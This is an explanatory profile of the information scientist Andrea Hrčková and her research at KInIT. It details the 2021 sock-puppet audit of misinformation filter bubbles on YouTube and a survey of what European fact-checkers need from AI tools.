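# Andrea Hrčková: career and research on human-centred AI

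## Education, career and role at the Kempelen Institute

Andrea Hrčková is an information scientist at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a research institute in Bratislava, Slovakia. Information science, which developed largely around libraries, is the study of how people seek, organise, judge and use information. Her background is in this field, and she now works with computer scientists on artificial intelligence. Her name usually appears without accents in English-language papers, as Hrckova.

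KInIT's staff page, *Andrea Hrčková*, lists her research areas as human-centred AI, the social impacts of AI, and disinformation and manipulation online. Human-centred AI starts from what users need and keeps people in control of the system. Designers of a tool for journalists, for example, would first find out how journalists check a claim, then decide which step to hand to software. Misinformation is any false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation spread on purpose. A website that invents a story about vaccines to earn money from visitors spreads disinformation, while a reader who shares the story in good faith spreads only misinformation.

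Much of her recent work also involves language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict words from large amounts of text, so it can estimate how likely a sentence is or write a new one.

Hrčková co-authored a 2021 audit of misinformation on YouTube, a 2022 study of what European fact-checkers need from AI, and GEST, a dataset for measuring gender stereotypes in language models and machine translation.

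### From libraries to online manipulation

Hrčková holds a PhD in library and information science from Comenius University in Bratislava. KInIT does not give the year of the degree or the subject of the dissertation, and neither does AIoDP's *Andrea Hrckova*, her profile on the AI-on-Demand Platform, a European site where researchers share AI resources. The earliest dated record of her career is a bachelor's thesis on user identity and role in social media, which Hrčková supervised and Barbora Vrábelová defended in 2014. Hrčková may not have had the PhD by then, since doctoral students in Slovakia also teach.

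KInIT lists nine theses that she supervised between 2014 and 2019, five at master's level and four at bachelor's. It does not name the university, which was probably Comenius. Some theses were on librarianship, including one on turning library services into games (2017) and one on using linked open data, a way of publishing records so that machines can connect them with records elsewhere (2019). One student used eye-tracking to test academic websites (2016), and another studied how hidden labels in a page's code affect its place in search results (2017). Martina Matheidesová wrote about information manipulation in social media (2015), and Nikola Kozová wrote about information as a call to action in persuasive design (2016).

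These dates suggest an overlap rather than a change of field, since manipulation was already a thesis topic in 2015 and library topics still appeared in 2019. A selected list of theses is weak evidence of a supervisor's own interests because students often propose their topics, but her articles cover a similar range. Her author page at ITlib, a Slovak journal on information technologies and libraries, lists seven titles. Their subjects include e-commerce in European information policy, interactive search systems, discussion forums as a type of social media, and how students can help libraries with marketing. One is a report on a 2017 conference, and another describes the course of study at the Comenius department of library and information science.

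Hrčková wrote the seventh, on defences against filter bubbles, with Tomáš Mirga. She had supervised his bachelor's thesis on the theory of filter bubbles, which he defended in 2018. According to ITlib's *Tomáš Mirga*, he also wrote for the journal about troll farms, which are organised groups that post under false identities to sway public opinion.

A filter bubble is a state in which personalised recommendations show a user mostly one kind of content. It supposedly forms through a loop in which a platform records what someone clicks, infers a preference and offers more of the same. The next clicks then come from a narrower selection, which strengthens the inference. *Filter bubbles* (2025), an entry by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, traces the idea to the writer Eli Pariser in 2011. Pariser worried that people would stop meeting views unlike their own,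 and that polarisation would be one result. AlgoSoc adds that empirical evidence has cast doubt on whether filter bubbles exist and how much they matter. This doubt is relevant to advice on defending against filter bubbles, which can only help people who are in one.

The title of the ITlib article mentions "defensive strategies and tactics". KInIT's popular post *Filter bubbles distort reality. How to avoid them?* (February 2021) gives an idea of what such defences look like. It recommends search engines that do not tailor results to the user, browser plug-ins that remove personalisation from social networks, and stricter privacy settings. It also asks readers to seek out opinions they disagree with, while acknowledging that this is hard. The post does not name Hrčková and is credited on the website to Marianna Palkova, so it is evidence of what people at the institute thought and only indirectly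 of what Hrčková did.

There is some tension in the post's argument. It first tells readers to take responsibility for their own bubbles and not blame the algorithms, but by the end it concedes that not everyone can defend themselves online and welcomes European measures such as the data protection regulation GDPR. It then announces an audit, an outside test of a platform's behaviour, to find out how quickly a YouTube user can fall into a bubble and get out again. Hrčková later co-authored the audit.

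### The link with computer scientists

KInIT lists four grant projects on Hrčková's staff page, and they give the best available dates for her move towards computer science.

| Project | Years | Principal investigator | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling of the Information Environment of Digital Scholarship | 2015–2017 | not given | not given |
| Human Information Behavior in the Digital Space | 2016–2020 | Mária Bieliková | Comenius University |
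| Automated Recognition of Antisocial Behaviour in Online Communities | 2018–2020 | Pavol Návrat | Comenius University, Technical University in Košice |
| Misinformation Detection in Healthcare Domain | 2018–2020 | Mária Bieliková | Bar-Ilan University |

The project on human information behaviour is the most relevant of the four because it linked Bieliková, a computer scientist, with the university where Hrčková had trained. It probably brought Hrčková and Bieliková together, but this is an inference, as KInIT does not describe Hrčková's part in any of the projects or say when she joined them.

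One product of the project, Fázik's book *Informačná gramotnosť generácie Z* (2020, "The information literacy of Generation Z"), is a work of information science that does not centre on an algorithm. It reworks a doctoral dissertation on how first-year trainee teachers at Comenius understand information literacy. The two projects that began in 2018 are closer to Hrčková's later subjects, since both aimed to detect harmful or false content automatically.

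In 2020 the collaboration produced a conference paper on how mainstream and partisan news sites in Central Europe link to one another. It is the earliest paper in Hrčková's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. She is its first author, followed by Róbert Móro, Ivan Srba and Bieliková. A longer version appeared in the journal *Online Information Review* in 2022.

The subject suits her training in information science, where counting citations between articles, a standard method, is similar to counting links between websites. The 2020 paper also dealt with link building, the practice of getting links from other sites to rise in search results, and one of her students had written a thesis on search ranking three years earlier. Her contribution as an information scientist is therefore easier to see in this paper than in her other early publications with computer scientists.

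### KInIT and its people

KInIT opened in 2020. It combines academic research on AI with work for companies, and is named after Wolfgang von Kempelen, the eighteenth-century inventor from what is now Bratislava. The institute does not say when Hrčková joined, and the four grant projects on her staff page don't help to date her appointment because they all began before KInIT existed. She may have joined in 2020 or 2021, since she co-authored the 2021 YouTube audit, though co-authors can have different employers. By August 2024 she was listing a KInIT address on her papers.

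Bieliková co-founded the institute and heads it. According to WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the Slovak security company ESET, a partner of KInIT, Bieliková has worked in human-computer interaction, user modelling and personalisation. User modelling means building a picture of a person from their behaviour, and personalisation means adapting a system to that picture. Recommendation algorithms do both, so Bieliková's earlier work bears directly on filter bubbles.

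Ivan Srba works on machine learning and automatic language processing. KInIT's page *Ivan Srba* lists auditing social media algorithms as a main interest, along with supporting media professionals. According to the ESET Science Award page *Ivan Srba*, written when he was a finalist for a Slovak prize for scientists under 35, his work helps fact-checkers and journalists assess disinformation posts efficiently.

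Hrčková co-wrote the news-link papers, the YouTube audit and the fact-checker study with Srba, Bieliková and Róbert Móro, a researcher at KInIT.

Jakub Šimko, another KInIT researcher, co-authored the audit and the fact-checker study with her, and led a 2021 paper on making audits of social media continuous and automatic. Marián Šimko, a different person, co-authored the GEST dataset.

### Present work

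According to KInIT, Hrčková's interest in user needs developed at the institute. She studies what different groups want from AI and adapts tools to suit them. She sees a use for AI in repetitive or time-consuming work. The users KInIT mentions include fact-checkers, administrative staff and doctoral students in AI. AIoDP also says that her work supports fact-checking and academic research.

In her job, Hrčková has also helped to prepare datasets on disinformation and gender stereotypes, and has taken part in experiments with them. KInIT stresses her interest in the qualitative side of datasets and her care over terminology. The two are connected because programs that detect disinformation learn from examples that people have labelled. If two labellers understand "disinformation" differently, the program learns from inconsistent labels. Cataloguers also have to decide what a category covers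 and apply it consistently.

She teaches people to use language models as well, and in particular to write prompts, the instructions a user gives to a model.

Hrčková reviews for journals in both of her fields. KInIT lists the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in one, and *Online Information Review* and *Telematics and Informatics* in the other. She has sat on the programme committees, which choose papers, for Digital Humanism and for Aequitas, a workshop on fairness and bias at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. She has also kept her ties with librarians and helped to organise Knihovnícky barcamp, an informal meeting for the profession.

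KInIT lists Hrčková as a "Researcher" on her staff page and in its list of employees, while AIoDP lists her as a "Senior Researcher". Neither profile is dated, so a promotion could explain the difference. It may also mean very little, since KInIT gives Juraj Podroužek's position as "Lead and Researcher" but describes him as a "Senior Researcher" in the text below it.

### AI ethics and public statements

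Podroužek, who has a PhD in philosophy, heads KInIT's Ethics and Human Values in Technology team. In the KInIT interview *Meet Juraj Podroužek*, he says the team mostly runs workshops in which developers, sales staff and sometimes managers discuss the ethical, social and legal risks of a system they are building. The workshops may produce a risk register, a list of dangers that the developers keep using after the ethicists leave. Podroužek recalls that he and Bieliková at first handled the subject largely by themselves, until the lawyer Matúš Mesarčík took on regulation.

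That account does not mention Hrčková, and her staff page does not connect her with the team, so she appears to be a colleague of the ethics team rather than a member. KInIT's list of employees gives the title "Ethics Specialist" to Adrián Gavorník, not to her. She co-authored the 2021 YouTube audit with Podroužek, and the extended version with Gavorník as well, but that version has eleven authors, so shared authorship is weak evidence of who belongs to which team.

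The Slovak newspaper *Denník N* spoke to Podroužek about the ethics of AI in April 2021, according to KInIT's *It is a problem if we do not understand how AI works* (2021). No comparable interview, talk or post by Hrčková in her own name about AI ethics, regulation or risk has surfaced.

For the paper *AI Research is not Magic, it has to be Reproducible and Responsible* (2024), Hrčková and five co-authors surveyed 28 doctoral candidates in AI from 13 European countries about the obstacles they face. Hrčková is first and corresponding author, which normally means a leading part in the work. Her co-authors are Jennifer Renoux of Örebro University in Sweden, Rafael Tolosana Calasanz of the University of Zaragoza in Spain, and three KInIT researchers, including Šimko.

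The students had trouble finding datasets, models and records of experiments, and the quality of what they found was often a problem. They struggled to replicate experiments from published papers. They also complained that the field lacked trustworthiness and cooperation between disciplines.

In response, Hrčková and colleagues want AI conferences and journals in general to adopt reproducibility initiatives, and researchers from different disciplines to work together more closely, especially on data management. They also call for better tools to track versions of datasets and code, and for shared computing infrastructure where researchers can find, run and verify one another's experiments. The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2024 and came out in a book in 2026.

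With twenty-eight people from thirteen countries, or about two per country, the group is large enough to show which difficulties exist, but too small to show how common they are across Europe. Bieliková, a senior researcher, shares the students' concern about replication. In a profile for the ESET Science Award, she describes replicating results and evaluating models as a problem for the whole research community, and as a reason why KInIT builds datasets.

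"Responsible" in the paper's title therefore refers fairly specifically to how researchers document, share and check their work. The recommendations don't indicate how Hrčková thinks governments should regulate AI or how dangerous she thinks it might become.

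## The 2021 test of misinformation on YouTube

In its February 2021 post on filter bubbles, KInIT asked whether people could get out of a bubble by simply changing what they watch, or would have to erase their whole history. KInIT also announced an audit in the post, which began six days later. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) reported in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* that YouTube's recommendations to automated accounts usually improved after the accounts watched videos debunking a conspiracy theory. The effect depended on the topic, and in some cases no bubble had formed.

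The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2021 ACM Conference on Recommender Systems in Amsterdam, which accepted 18% of submissions, according to KInIT. One of the institute's doctoral students presented it, according to the student's account in *Insider’s notes from an award-winning A-ranked conference RecSys*, and Róbert Móro explained it on Slovak television. Hrčková is eighth of the ten authors, and no source describes her part. Five authors, whom the paper does not name, labelled videos by hand. Hrčková may have been one of them, since she has worked on disinformation datasets.

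### What the audit measured

A recommender system chooses what to show people based on what they have done before, such as the videos they have watched. On YouTube, it fills the home page and the list beside the current video. YouTube can also adjust search results based on a user's history. Its engineers have published some research on the system, but outsiders mostly must infer how it works from what it shows.

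Tomlein and colleagues define a misinformation filter bubble as a state in which most of the content a platform offers someone supports one or more false claims. The larger the share of such content, the deeper the person is in the bubble. This definition makes a bubble measurable, but it doesn't cover what the viewer believes.

An auditor can collect this content from volunteers or from bots. Using volunteers makes it hard to separate the algorithm's influence from people's own preferences and raises privacy problems, so the team used bots, known in this field as sock puppets, which all follow the same script.

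They covered five conspiracy theories:

- the US authorities knew about or organised the 9/11 attacks
- NASA staged the moon landing
- aircraft trails contain dangerous chemicals ("chemtrails")
- the Earth is flat
- vaccines cause illnesses such as autism

All five come from an audit that Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra of Virginia Tech carried out in mid-2019. The KInIT team reused them to check whether YouTube had improved since then, as the company had promised.

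### One account's run

On an account with the 9/11 topic, for example, the bot opened a private browser window and logged in to YouTube under an invented American name, with a birth date of 6 June 1990 and no stated gender. It connected from northern Virginia to match the earlier audit.

Before watching anything, the bot records the videos on the home page and the results of five searches, such as "9/11 conspiracy". It waits 20 minutes after each search because earlier research found that a search can affect the results of the next one for about 11 minutes.

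The bot then plays 40 popular videos that promote 9/11 conspiracy theories, in random order and for up to 30 minutes each. After every video, it saves the 20 recommendations listed beside it, then visits the home page and saves the recommendations there. After every second video, it repeats the five searches.

Next, it does the same with 40 videos that debunk the theories. Finally, it deletes the account's history so that another run can use the account. The waits after searches alone add up to nearly three days, and the runs for a topic took about five days on average.

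The team chose 40 videos after a trial in which a bubble sometimes appeared after 20 videos and sometimes took 30 or more. In the same trial, two identical runs shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. To deal with this noise, the team ran ten bots on each topic, or 50 in all, which together recorded 17,405 different videos.

### Labels and scores

The authors couldn't watch all of these videos, so they labelled every search result, along with the recommendations beside the first two videos of a run and the last two of each phase. That came to 2,914 different videos. They left out the home page videos, which were the most numerous and varied.

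A video counted as promoting if it supported the conspiracy theory, debunking if it argued against the theory, and neutral if it discussed the theory without taking a side. Other codes covered misinformation on a different topic and videos with no misinformation, such as a guide to cooking bacon. Videos that mocked a theory had their own code but counted as debunking in the analysis. 244 videos promoted misinformation, 628 debunked or mocked it, 184 were neutral and 1,829 were not about misinformation. The other 29 had no usable label, in some cases because YouTube had removed them.

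The authors first tested their consistency by relabelling videos from the 2019 audit. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement with the 2019 labels was lower, at 0.688, which adds some uncertainty to comparisons between the two audits. One person then labelled each new video, and a second reviewed only the difficult ones.

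The work also carried risks for other people, which the team discussed in ethics workshops. The bots played only videos with at least 1,000 views, to avoid boosting obscure misinformation. The labellers took regular breaks and completed a questionnaire on belief in conspiracy theories, and none showed a tendency towards such beliefs at the end. KInIT's *E-tika podcast* summary nevertheless lists the amount of manual work and the labellers' possible biases as problems for this kind of audit.

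For scoring, a promoting video is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and a debunking one −1. The score for recommendations is the plain average. If four videos in a list of ten promote a theory, one debunks it and five are neutral, the list scores 0.3. Search results need a different formula, because people look at the top of the page first:

$$\text{SERP-MS} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} x_r\,(n-r+1)}{n(n+1)/2}$$

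Here $n$ is the number of results and $x_r$ is the value of the video at rank $r$. In a list of ten, the top result has a weight of 10 and the last a weight of 1, and the weights sum to 55. A list with one promoting video among neutral ones therefore scores 0.18 if that video is at the top and 0.02 if it is at the bottom. On both scales, a lower score means less misinformation or more debunking.

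### Results by topic

The table gives the average scores for the top ten recommendations and the top ten search results.

| Topic | Recommendations: start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos | Search: start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
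| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.59 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.68 |

Recommendations became significantly worse in only two topics, 9/11 and vaccines. The share of recommended videos that promoted misinformation rose from 14% to 43% for 9/11, and from 2% to 13% for vaccines. Still, 56% of the 9/11 recommendations were neutral. The authors add that 9/11 served as a gateway to misinformation on other topics.

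After the debunking videos, recommendations improved significantly in every topic except the moon landing, where no bubble had formed. The share of videos promoting misinformation fell back to 13% for 9/11 and to zero for vaccines. Scores for chemtrails and flat earth ended better than they began, but neither topic had shown a significant bubble. The term "bursting" therefore fits at most two of the five topics, 9/11 and vaccines.

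Search results did not get significantly worse on any topic after 40 videos promoting misinformation, and those for flat earth improved, contrary to what the researchers expected. By the end of the run, search scores were slightly but significantly better than at the start for all topics except 9/11.

### Did the accounts' history cause the change?

The design makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a change in the account's history. The recommendations labelled at the end of the first phase appeared beside videos promoting a conspiracy theory, while those labelled at the end of the second appeared beside videos debunking one. YouTube's suggestions depend partly on the video that is playing, so an account with no history might have seen a similar difference.

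The team's longer follow-up supports this reading. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2023) found that the bubble effect dropped suddenly once the accounts switched to debunking videos. They took this as a sign that recommendations depend strongly on context. If YouTube had been slowly updating its profile of the user, the change should have been more gradual. If recommendations do depend on context, a person who went back to a conspiracy video might see the old recommendations beside it, but this is untested because no bot went back to videos promoting misinformation.

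The growth of the 9/11 and vaccine bubbles is better evidence that watch history had an effect, because both measurements were taken beside videos promoting misinformation. A change in the video playing alongside could not explain the changes in search results either, but those changes were small, and the audit had no control accounts that watched only unrelated videos. Some of the improvement could have come from new uploads during the run. The flat earth results improved while the bots were watching flat earth propaganda, which shows that scores could change for other reasons.

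Hrčková is the eighth of eleven authors on the follow-up, which first appeared as a preprint in October 2022. It reuses the recordings from March 2021 rather than running a second test. Srba and colleagues trained a program on the hand-made labels and used it to classify the remaining videos, including those on the home page. The program's accuracy was 0.82, so nearly one label in five was wrong. The main conclusions stayed the same, although some of the changes in search results were no longer statistically significant.

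### Comparison with the 2019 audit

Overall, Tomlein and colleagues found no significant change since 2019. The average search score went from −0.46 to −0.42 and the recommendation score from −0.07 to −0.04, both slightly worse.

Some individual topics changed more than these averages. Recommendations about the moon landing improved, with the share of debunking videos rising from 23% to 40%. Results on vaccines got worse in both search and recommendations. Videos debunking vaccine myths fell from 77% to 19% of those YouTube listed to play next, mostly because neutral videos replaced them. Videos promoting the myths rose from 1% to 11%.

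These figures depend on which videos were available as well as on YouTube's policies. The pandemic had brought many new videos about vaccines, and a Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title turned up in the chemtrails results. The authors suspect that new content explains most of the changes. The bots' histories also differed, with 40 promoting videos in 2021 and 20 in 2019, and a longer history could produce a deeper bubble. The authors still considered the methods similar enough to compare the amount of misinformation after the promoting videos. Their result is evidence against a large improvement, but YouTube may still have improved its algorithm while the available videos got worse.

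### Scripted accounts and real viewers

Few people watch 40 videos in a row about one conspiracy theory. The bots also worked from a fixed list, so they never liked a video, subscribed to a channel or clicked on a recommendation. The audit therefore measured what YouTube offered, not whether a person would have watched it. In the European Research Council article *News beyond the echo chamber*, the researcher Damian Trilling says that most users don't simply take whatever an algorithm suggests.

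Tomlein and colleagues list the missing interactions as a limitation and leave more human-like bots to future work. They defend the use of bots as a way to study the algorithm separately from human psychology. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, describes the same advantage of automated audits.

Although the viewing behaviour was artificial, the finding on search may well extend to ordinary viewers. If watching 40 conspiracy videos did not make search results worse, watching a few probably wouldn't either. The 9/11 bubble is harder to generalise because it appeared after unusually heavy viewing of one subject.

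Reusing accounts is another possible weakness. The researchers checked whether deleting an account's history reset YouTube's recommendations, and found no trace of earlier viewing. But the check used only five videos per topic, compared with 80 in a full run. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a YouTube audit in Kyrgyzstan, avoided the problem by using each automated account only once.

### Later audits

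The 2021 figures describe YouTube in one month, and the authors called for continuous, automatic audits because the amount of misinformation can change. Hrčková also co-authored Jakub Šimko's 2021 paper on such audits.

The bots in the 2021 test saved their first YouTube home page before watching anything. That step would probably record no recommendations today, because Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) observed in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* that the home page now shows none until a visitor has watched at least one video.

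Chouaki and her co-authors studied whether what people read on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations, which the 2021 audit did not cover. Their 100 bots visited news articles and then returned to YouTube. In an ordinary Chrome browser, recommendations afterwards were more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. There was no such increase in Brave, a browser that blocks tracking. The effect is very small, the results are preliminary, and a video can resemble a false claim without supporting it.

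KInIT's recent work has moved to TikTok. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, which Hrčková did not co-author, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to classify whether each video matched an account's interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest. This is a step towards the more human-like bots that the 2021 team wanted.

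In the main test, each account began with an interest in one divisive topic but also watched any cooking videos that TikTok offered. Cooking videos gradually displaced most of the misinformation topics. Over 15 days, the eight accounts on each topic saw 6 videos about climate change, 126 about vaccines and 735 about the flat earth. The eight accounts interested in US politics saw 5,117 political videos. Cooking videos made up about a quarter of what TikTok showed them and never outnumbered political ones.

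The contrast with the vaccine bubble of 2021 does not show that the problem has gone away, because the two studies used different platforms and designs. The 2021 bots had no harmless second interest for YouTube to develop. Pecher and colleagues also warn that TikTok may treat new bot accounts differently from real users, and that their results are specific to the period of the test.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to undergo independent audits, which gives a legal basis to the independent oversight called for in the 2021 paper. Because little is known about how well these audits work, Mesarcik, Pecher and Srba (2026) examined some of the resulting reports, including their coverage of the profiling of minors.

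## What European fact-checkers need from AI

In *Automated, not Automatic* (2025), Hrčková, Móro and colleagues asked professional fact-checkers in Europe what takes up their time and where AI could help. They wanted help with spotting suspicious content, finding evidence and tracking down copies of a false claim, but wanted to make the final judgement themselves.

The final version appeared in December 2025 in the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing* (volume 2, issue 4, article 17), about three years after the preprint. KInIT's web page uses the title "Automated, not Automatic", but the citation there has "Autonomation, Not Automation".

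Hrčková is the first of the five authors, who credit their results partly to collaboration between information scientists and computer scientists. Hrčková's training probably shows most in the questions about which sources fact-checkers consult, since information scientists often study people's needs by asking such questions.

### Autonomation

The word "autonomation" comes from Toyota, whose engineer Taiichi Ohno described the idea in a book on the company's production system. A machine does the routine work but stops when something goes wrong, and a worker then finds the cause. Hrčková and her co-authors use the word for AI that takes over suitable tasks but, unlike automation of the whole process, leaves judgement to people and lets them correct the machine.

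If a minister said that unemployment had halved, a fully automated system would look up the figures and publish a verdict. Under autonomation, the software would find the official statistics and any earlier fact-checks of the claim, and a fact-checker would decide whether the minister had used the figures fairly.

Where to draw the line between the two is partly a technical question, but the researchers mostly approached it by asking fact-checkers, as human-centred AI requires.

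### The interviews and the survey

Between December 2021 and February 2022, the team interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations. The interviewers asked which tasks were most repetitive or time-consuming, which sources people used and who reviewed their work. Some questions described a possible AI tool and asked whether it would be useful, which makes it easy to say yes. The team then read the transcripts several times, tagged passages by theme and grouped the tags.

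They picked 13 of the resulting problems for a survey, partly based on whether an AI tool for each would be feasible and affordable. A serious problem that no tool could solve was therefore less likely to appear in the ranking.

The survey ran from March to May 2022 and drew 24 responses from 20 countries. The sample is small, but according to Hrčková and colleagues it covered 62% of the active European signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), whose members commit to a code of principles.

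For each problem, respondents rated how often it came up, from 1 ("never") to 6 (several times a day), and how hard it was, from 1 to 5. The authors multiplied the medians, or middle answers, to get an importance score:

$$C(a_i) = \operatorname{med}(f_i) \times \operatorname{med}(l_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of activity $i$ and $l_i$ is its difficulty. If the median respondent filtered posts about once a day (5) and found it hard (4), filtering would score 20 out of 30.

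Multiplying these numbers treats them as quantities, although they only rank the answers. Moving from "about once a week" to "about once a day" adds one point, as does moving from "never" to "less than once a month". A slight nuisance that comes up several times a day scores 12 (6 × 2), the same as a hard task that comes up once a month (3 × 4). The score can separate the heaviest burdens from the lightest, but small differences between scores mean little.

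The difficulty scale also mixes difficulty with enjoyment. Its lowest answer was "No problem, I like to do it", so a demanding task that people enjoy could score low.

### Five stages of fact-checking

Hrčková and her co-authors divide fact-checking into monitoring, selection, communication with other fact-checkers, verification and dissemination. They say earlier AI research had largely left out monitoring, communication and parts of dissemination.

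Monitoring means watching news sites and social networks for claims that may need checking. One interviewee went through lists of notorious sources every morning, and some of the lists had about 800 social media pages. The interviewee used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed which posts were spreading. Meta also gives its fact-checking partners a separate tool, but the interviewees found it less useful for Slavic languages. Some created fake profiles that followed suspicious groups and people so that the platform would recommend more such sources. The YouTube audit used bots in much the same way to look for filter bubbles.

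Private messaging groups were harder to reach, and fact-checkers learned about their content mainly from readers' tips. Monitoring has probably become more difficult since the interviews. TweetDeck, a tool for following Twitter, became a paid product in July 2023, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024.

None of the organisations had general guidelines for choosing what to check. Fact-checkers considered how popular a claim was and estimated its effect on society by intuition. Most wanted a warning before a post went viral. Few analysed how their articles affected readers, because they lacked the staff.

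Communication inside each organisation worked well, but fact-checkers knew about only some of the work that others had published abroad. This matters because false stories cross borders. One interviewee said that many came from Germany. Another said that Russian trolls go through Germany because Poles distrust Russian sources. These are experienced people's impressions, which the study did not test by tracing stories. In the wider survey, coordination was a less urgent problem than the interviews had suggested.

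Verification includes finding evidence and judging the claim. Finding evidence was one of the heaviest burdens in the survey. Fact-checkers look for official statistics, government documents and original research, which are often in awkward formats or not public. They may also watch hours of parliamentary speeches to check whether a politician said something, so most interviewees wanted searchable transcripts in local languages.

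The fact-checkers used news reports mainly as background and did not treat Wikipedia as credible evidence. Among secondary sources, they mainly trusted other organisations' fact-checks. But researchers have often built datasets for automated fact-checking from Wikipedia, including the widely used FEVER. Hrčková and her colleagues conclude that tools trained or tested only on Wikipedia and mass media will never be enough for professionals. This may be too strong for training, since a program could learn from Wikipedia how to compare a claim with a text and then apply that skill to official documents. The conclusion is more convincing for testing, because a good score on FEVER does not show that a tool can find evidence a fact-checker would cite.

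The interviewees had no problem judging claims. They described it as partly intuitive, often consulted experts, and had at least one editor look at each article before publication. They enjoyed the work and saw no need for software to do it.

The organisations publish their fact-checks on their websites and on social media, mostly Facebook. Search engines can recognise a fact-check more easily if it uses ClaimReview, a standard set of labels for the claim, the verdict and other details. One organisation tried it on fifteen claims and found that filling in the fields by hand took too long.

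The paper also places the search for other versions of a false claim here. A claim may reappear in different words, as a screenshot or in another language, and a fact-check attached to one post doesn't appear on the others. One fact-checker said this search took about half of the organisation's time. In the survey, it was among the biggest problems, along with monitoring and finding evidence.

### Differences within Europe

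Fact-checkers in Eastern and Western Europe had mostly similar problems. Those in the East, which here includes Central Europe, more urgently needed to search existing fact-checks. Those in the West put more weight on alerts from messaging services such as WhatsApp and on detecting manipulated images.

The paper gives two explanations for the Eastern result. Google's search engine for fact-checks covers larger languages better, and Eastern fact-checkers often look at what Western ones have published, while the reverse seems rare. One respondent called a single database of all IFCN members' work "a fact-checker's dream".

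Fact-checkers working in Slovak, Czech, Hungarian and other languages for which AI developers have less data also had more trouble finding existing fact-checks and other versions of a claim. Judging by the countries listed, they came from the same 12 organisations as the Eastern group, and the 10 organisations they were compared with were the Western group. This is therefore hardly a separate finding, and the survey cannot show whether language, money or something else about the region caused the difference.

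The survey had 24 responses from 20 countries, but the article's regional comparison covers 22 organisations in 18 countries and its comparison by size covers 21. Some people may have skipped questions, or two people may have answered for the same organisation. With groups this small, a couple of missing answers could change a median.

Large organisations reported more difficulty than small ones with images, video and messaging services. According to the interviews, small organisations often lack the staff to attempt such work. This is another weakness of the importance score, since a task that an organisation lacks the staff to do gets a low frequency and so looks unimportant.

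The authors acknowledge that problems may vary with the kind of fact-checking an organisation does, and they call for research in Asia and Africa. They still expect their conclusions to apply widely because earlier studies elsewhere found similar problems. That expectation is reasonable for the general list of problems, but their ranking could easily differ in another region.

### From problems to tools

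Hrčková and her co-authors match the problems with seven tasks for AI. Three are additions to a list that Preslav Nakov and colleagues published in 2021:

- **Check-worthy document detection** picks out whole articles or posts that deserve a fact-checker's attention, before anyone looks for individual claims in them. It should work as soon as a post appears, without waiting for likes and shares.
- **Mapping to additional online content** starts from a finished fact-check and finds other posts that make the same claim. The program also has to recognise a post's stance, so that it doesn't flag people who repeat the claim in order to refute it.
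- **Summarisation and personalisation** uses a language model to turn a long fact-check into a short text for a particular platform or audience, which a person then edits.

The authors say that nobody had yet used their design recommendations to build and evaluate a tool. They do mention a related tool that searches existing fact-checks in many languages, and they say that identifying users' problems was an important first step in developing it. Matúš Pikuliak, Srba, Móro and other KInIT colleagues described the research behind that tool in a 2023 paper, which Hrčková did not co-author.

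The tool uses text embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages, so the tool can match a Slovak post to a German fact-check that shares no words with it. This meets one of the clearest needs in the survey. Researchers would have to compare fact-checkers' work with and without the tool to show that it saves time.

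The authors thought fact-checkers' other wishes looked unrealistic. Ranking posts by their effect on society would require long-term research into what misinformation does. A shared global tool would be expensive to maintain. Ideal verification would need structured data from governments, and attaching fact-checks to every copy of a claim would need social media companies to cooperate.

### Support or replacement

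The article ends with the position that AI should "empower, not replace people". This fits KInIT's description of Hrčková as someone who believes in AI as a help with repetitive work. The study supports that belief for fact-checkers, at least as a description of what they want.

The paper gives several reasons for leaving the verdict to people, and some are weaker now than others. Fact-checkers enjoy this work, which is a good reason not to start by automating it but doesn't show whether a machine could do it. The paper also argues that complex statements and conversations with experts call for human judgement. One respondent could hardly believe that a machine would ever recognise the misinterpretation of scientific studies or statistics. Language models can now do this in many cases. They can also search official sources, read documents in smaller European languages and write a reasoned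 verdict, so the argument that machines can't do the work is much weaker than it was in 2022.

Responsibility is a better argument today. One interviewee pointed out that journalists "can be sued for everything we write", and an organisation that publishes a machine's mistake is still responsible for it. This risk seems to be growing. According to *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry*, Media Rights Agenda's summary of an IFCN report, more fact-checking organisations are facing lawsuits.

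Fact-checkers' use of AI has so far stayed close to autonomation. According to Media Rights Agenda, they increasingly use it for research, translation and producing content, while people still make the judgements. *Fact-checking*, the European Journalism Observatory's report on a conference panel, describes the same division and adds that human control is central to fact-checkers' professional identity. Both accounts rely on what fact-checkers say about their own work, and fact-checkers have an interest in keeping the part of it that defines their profession.

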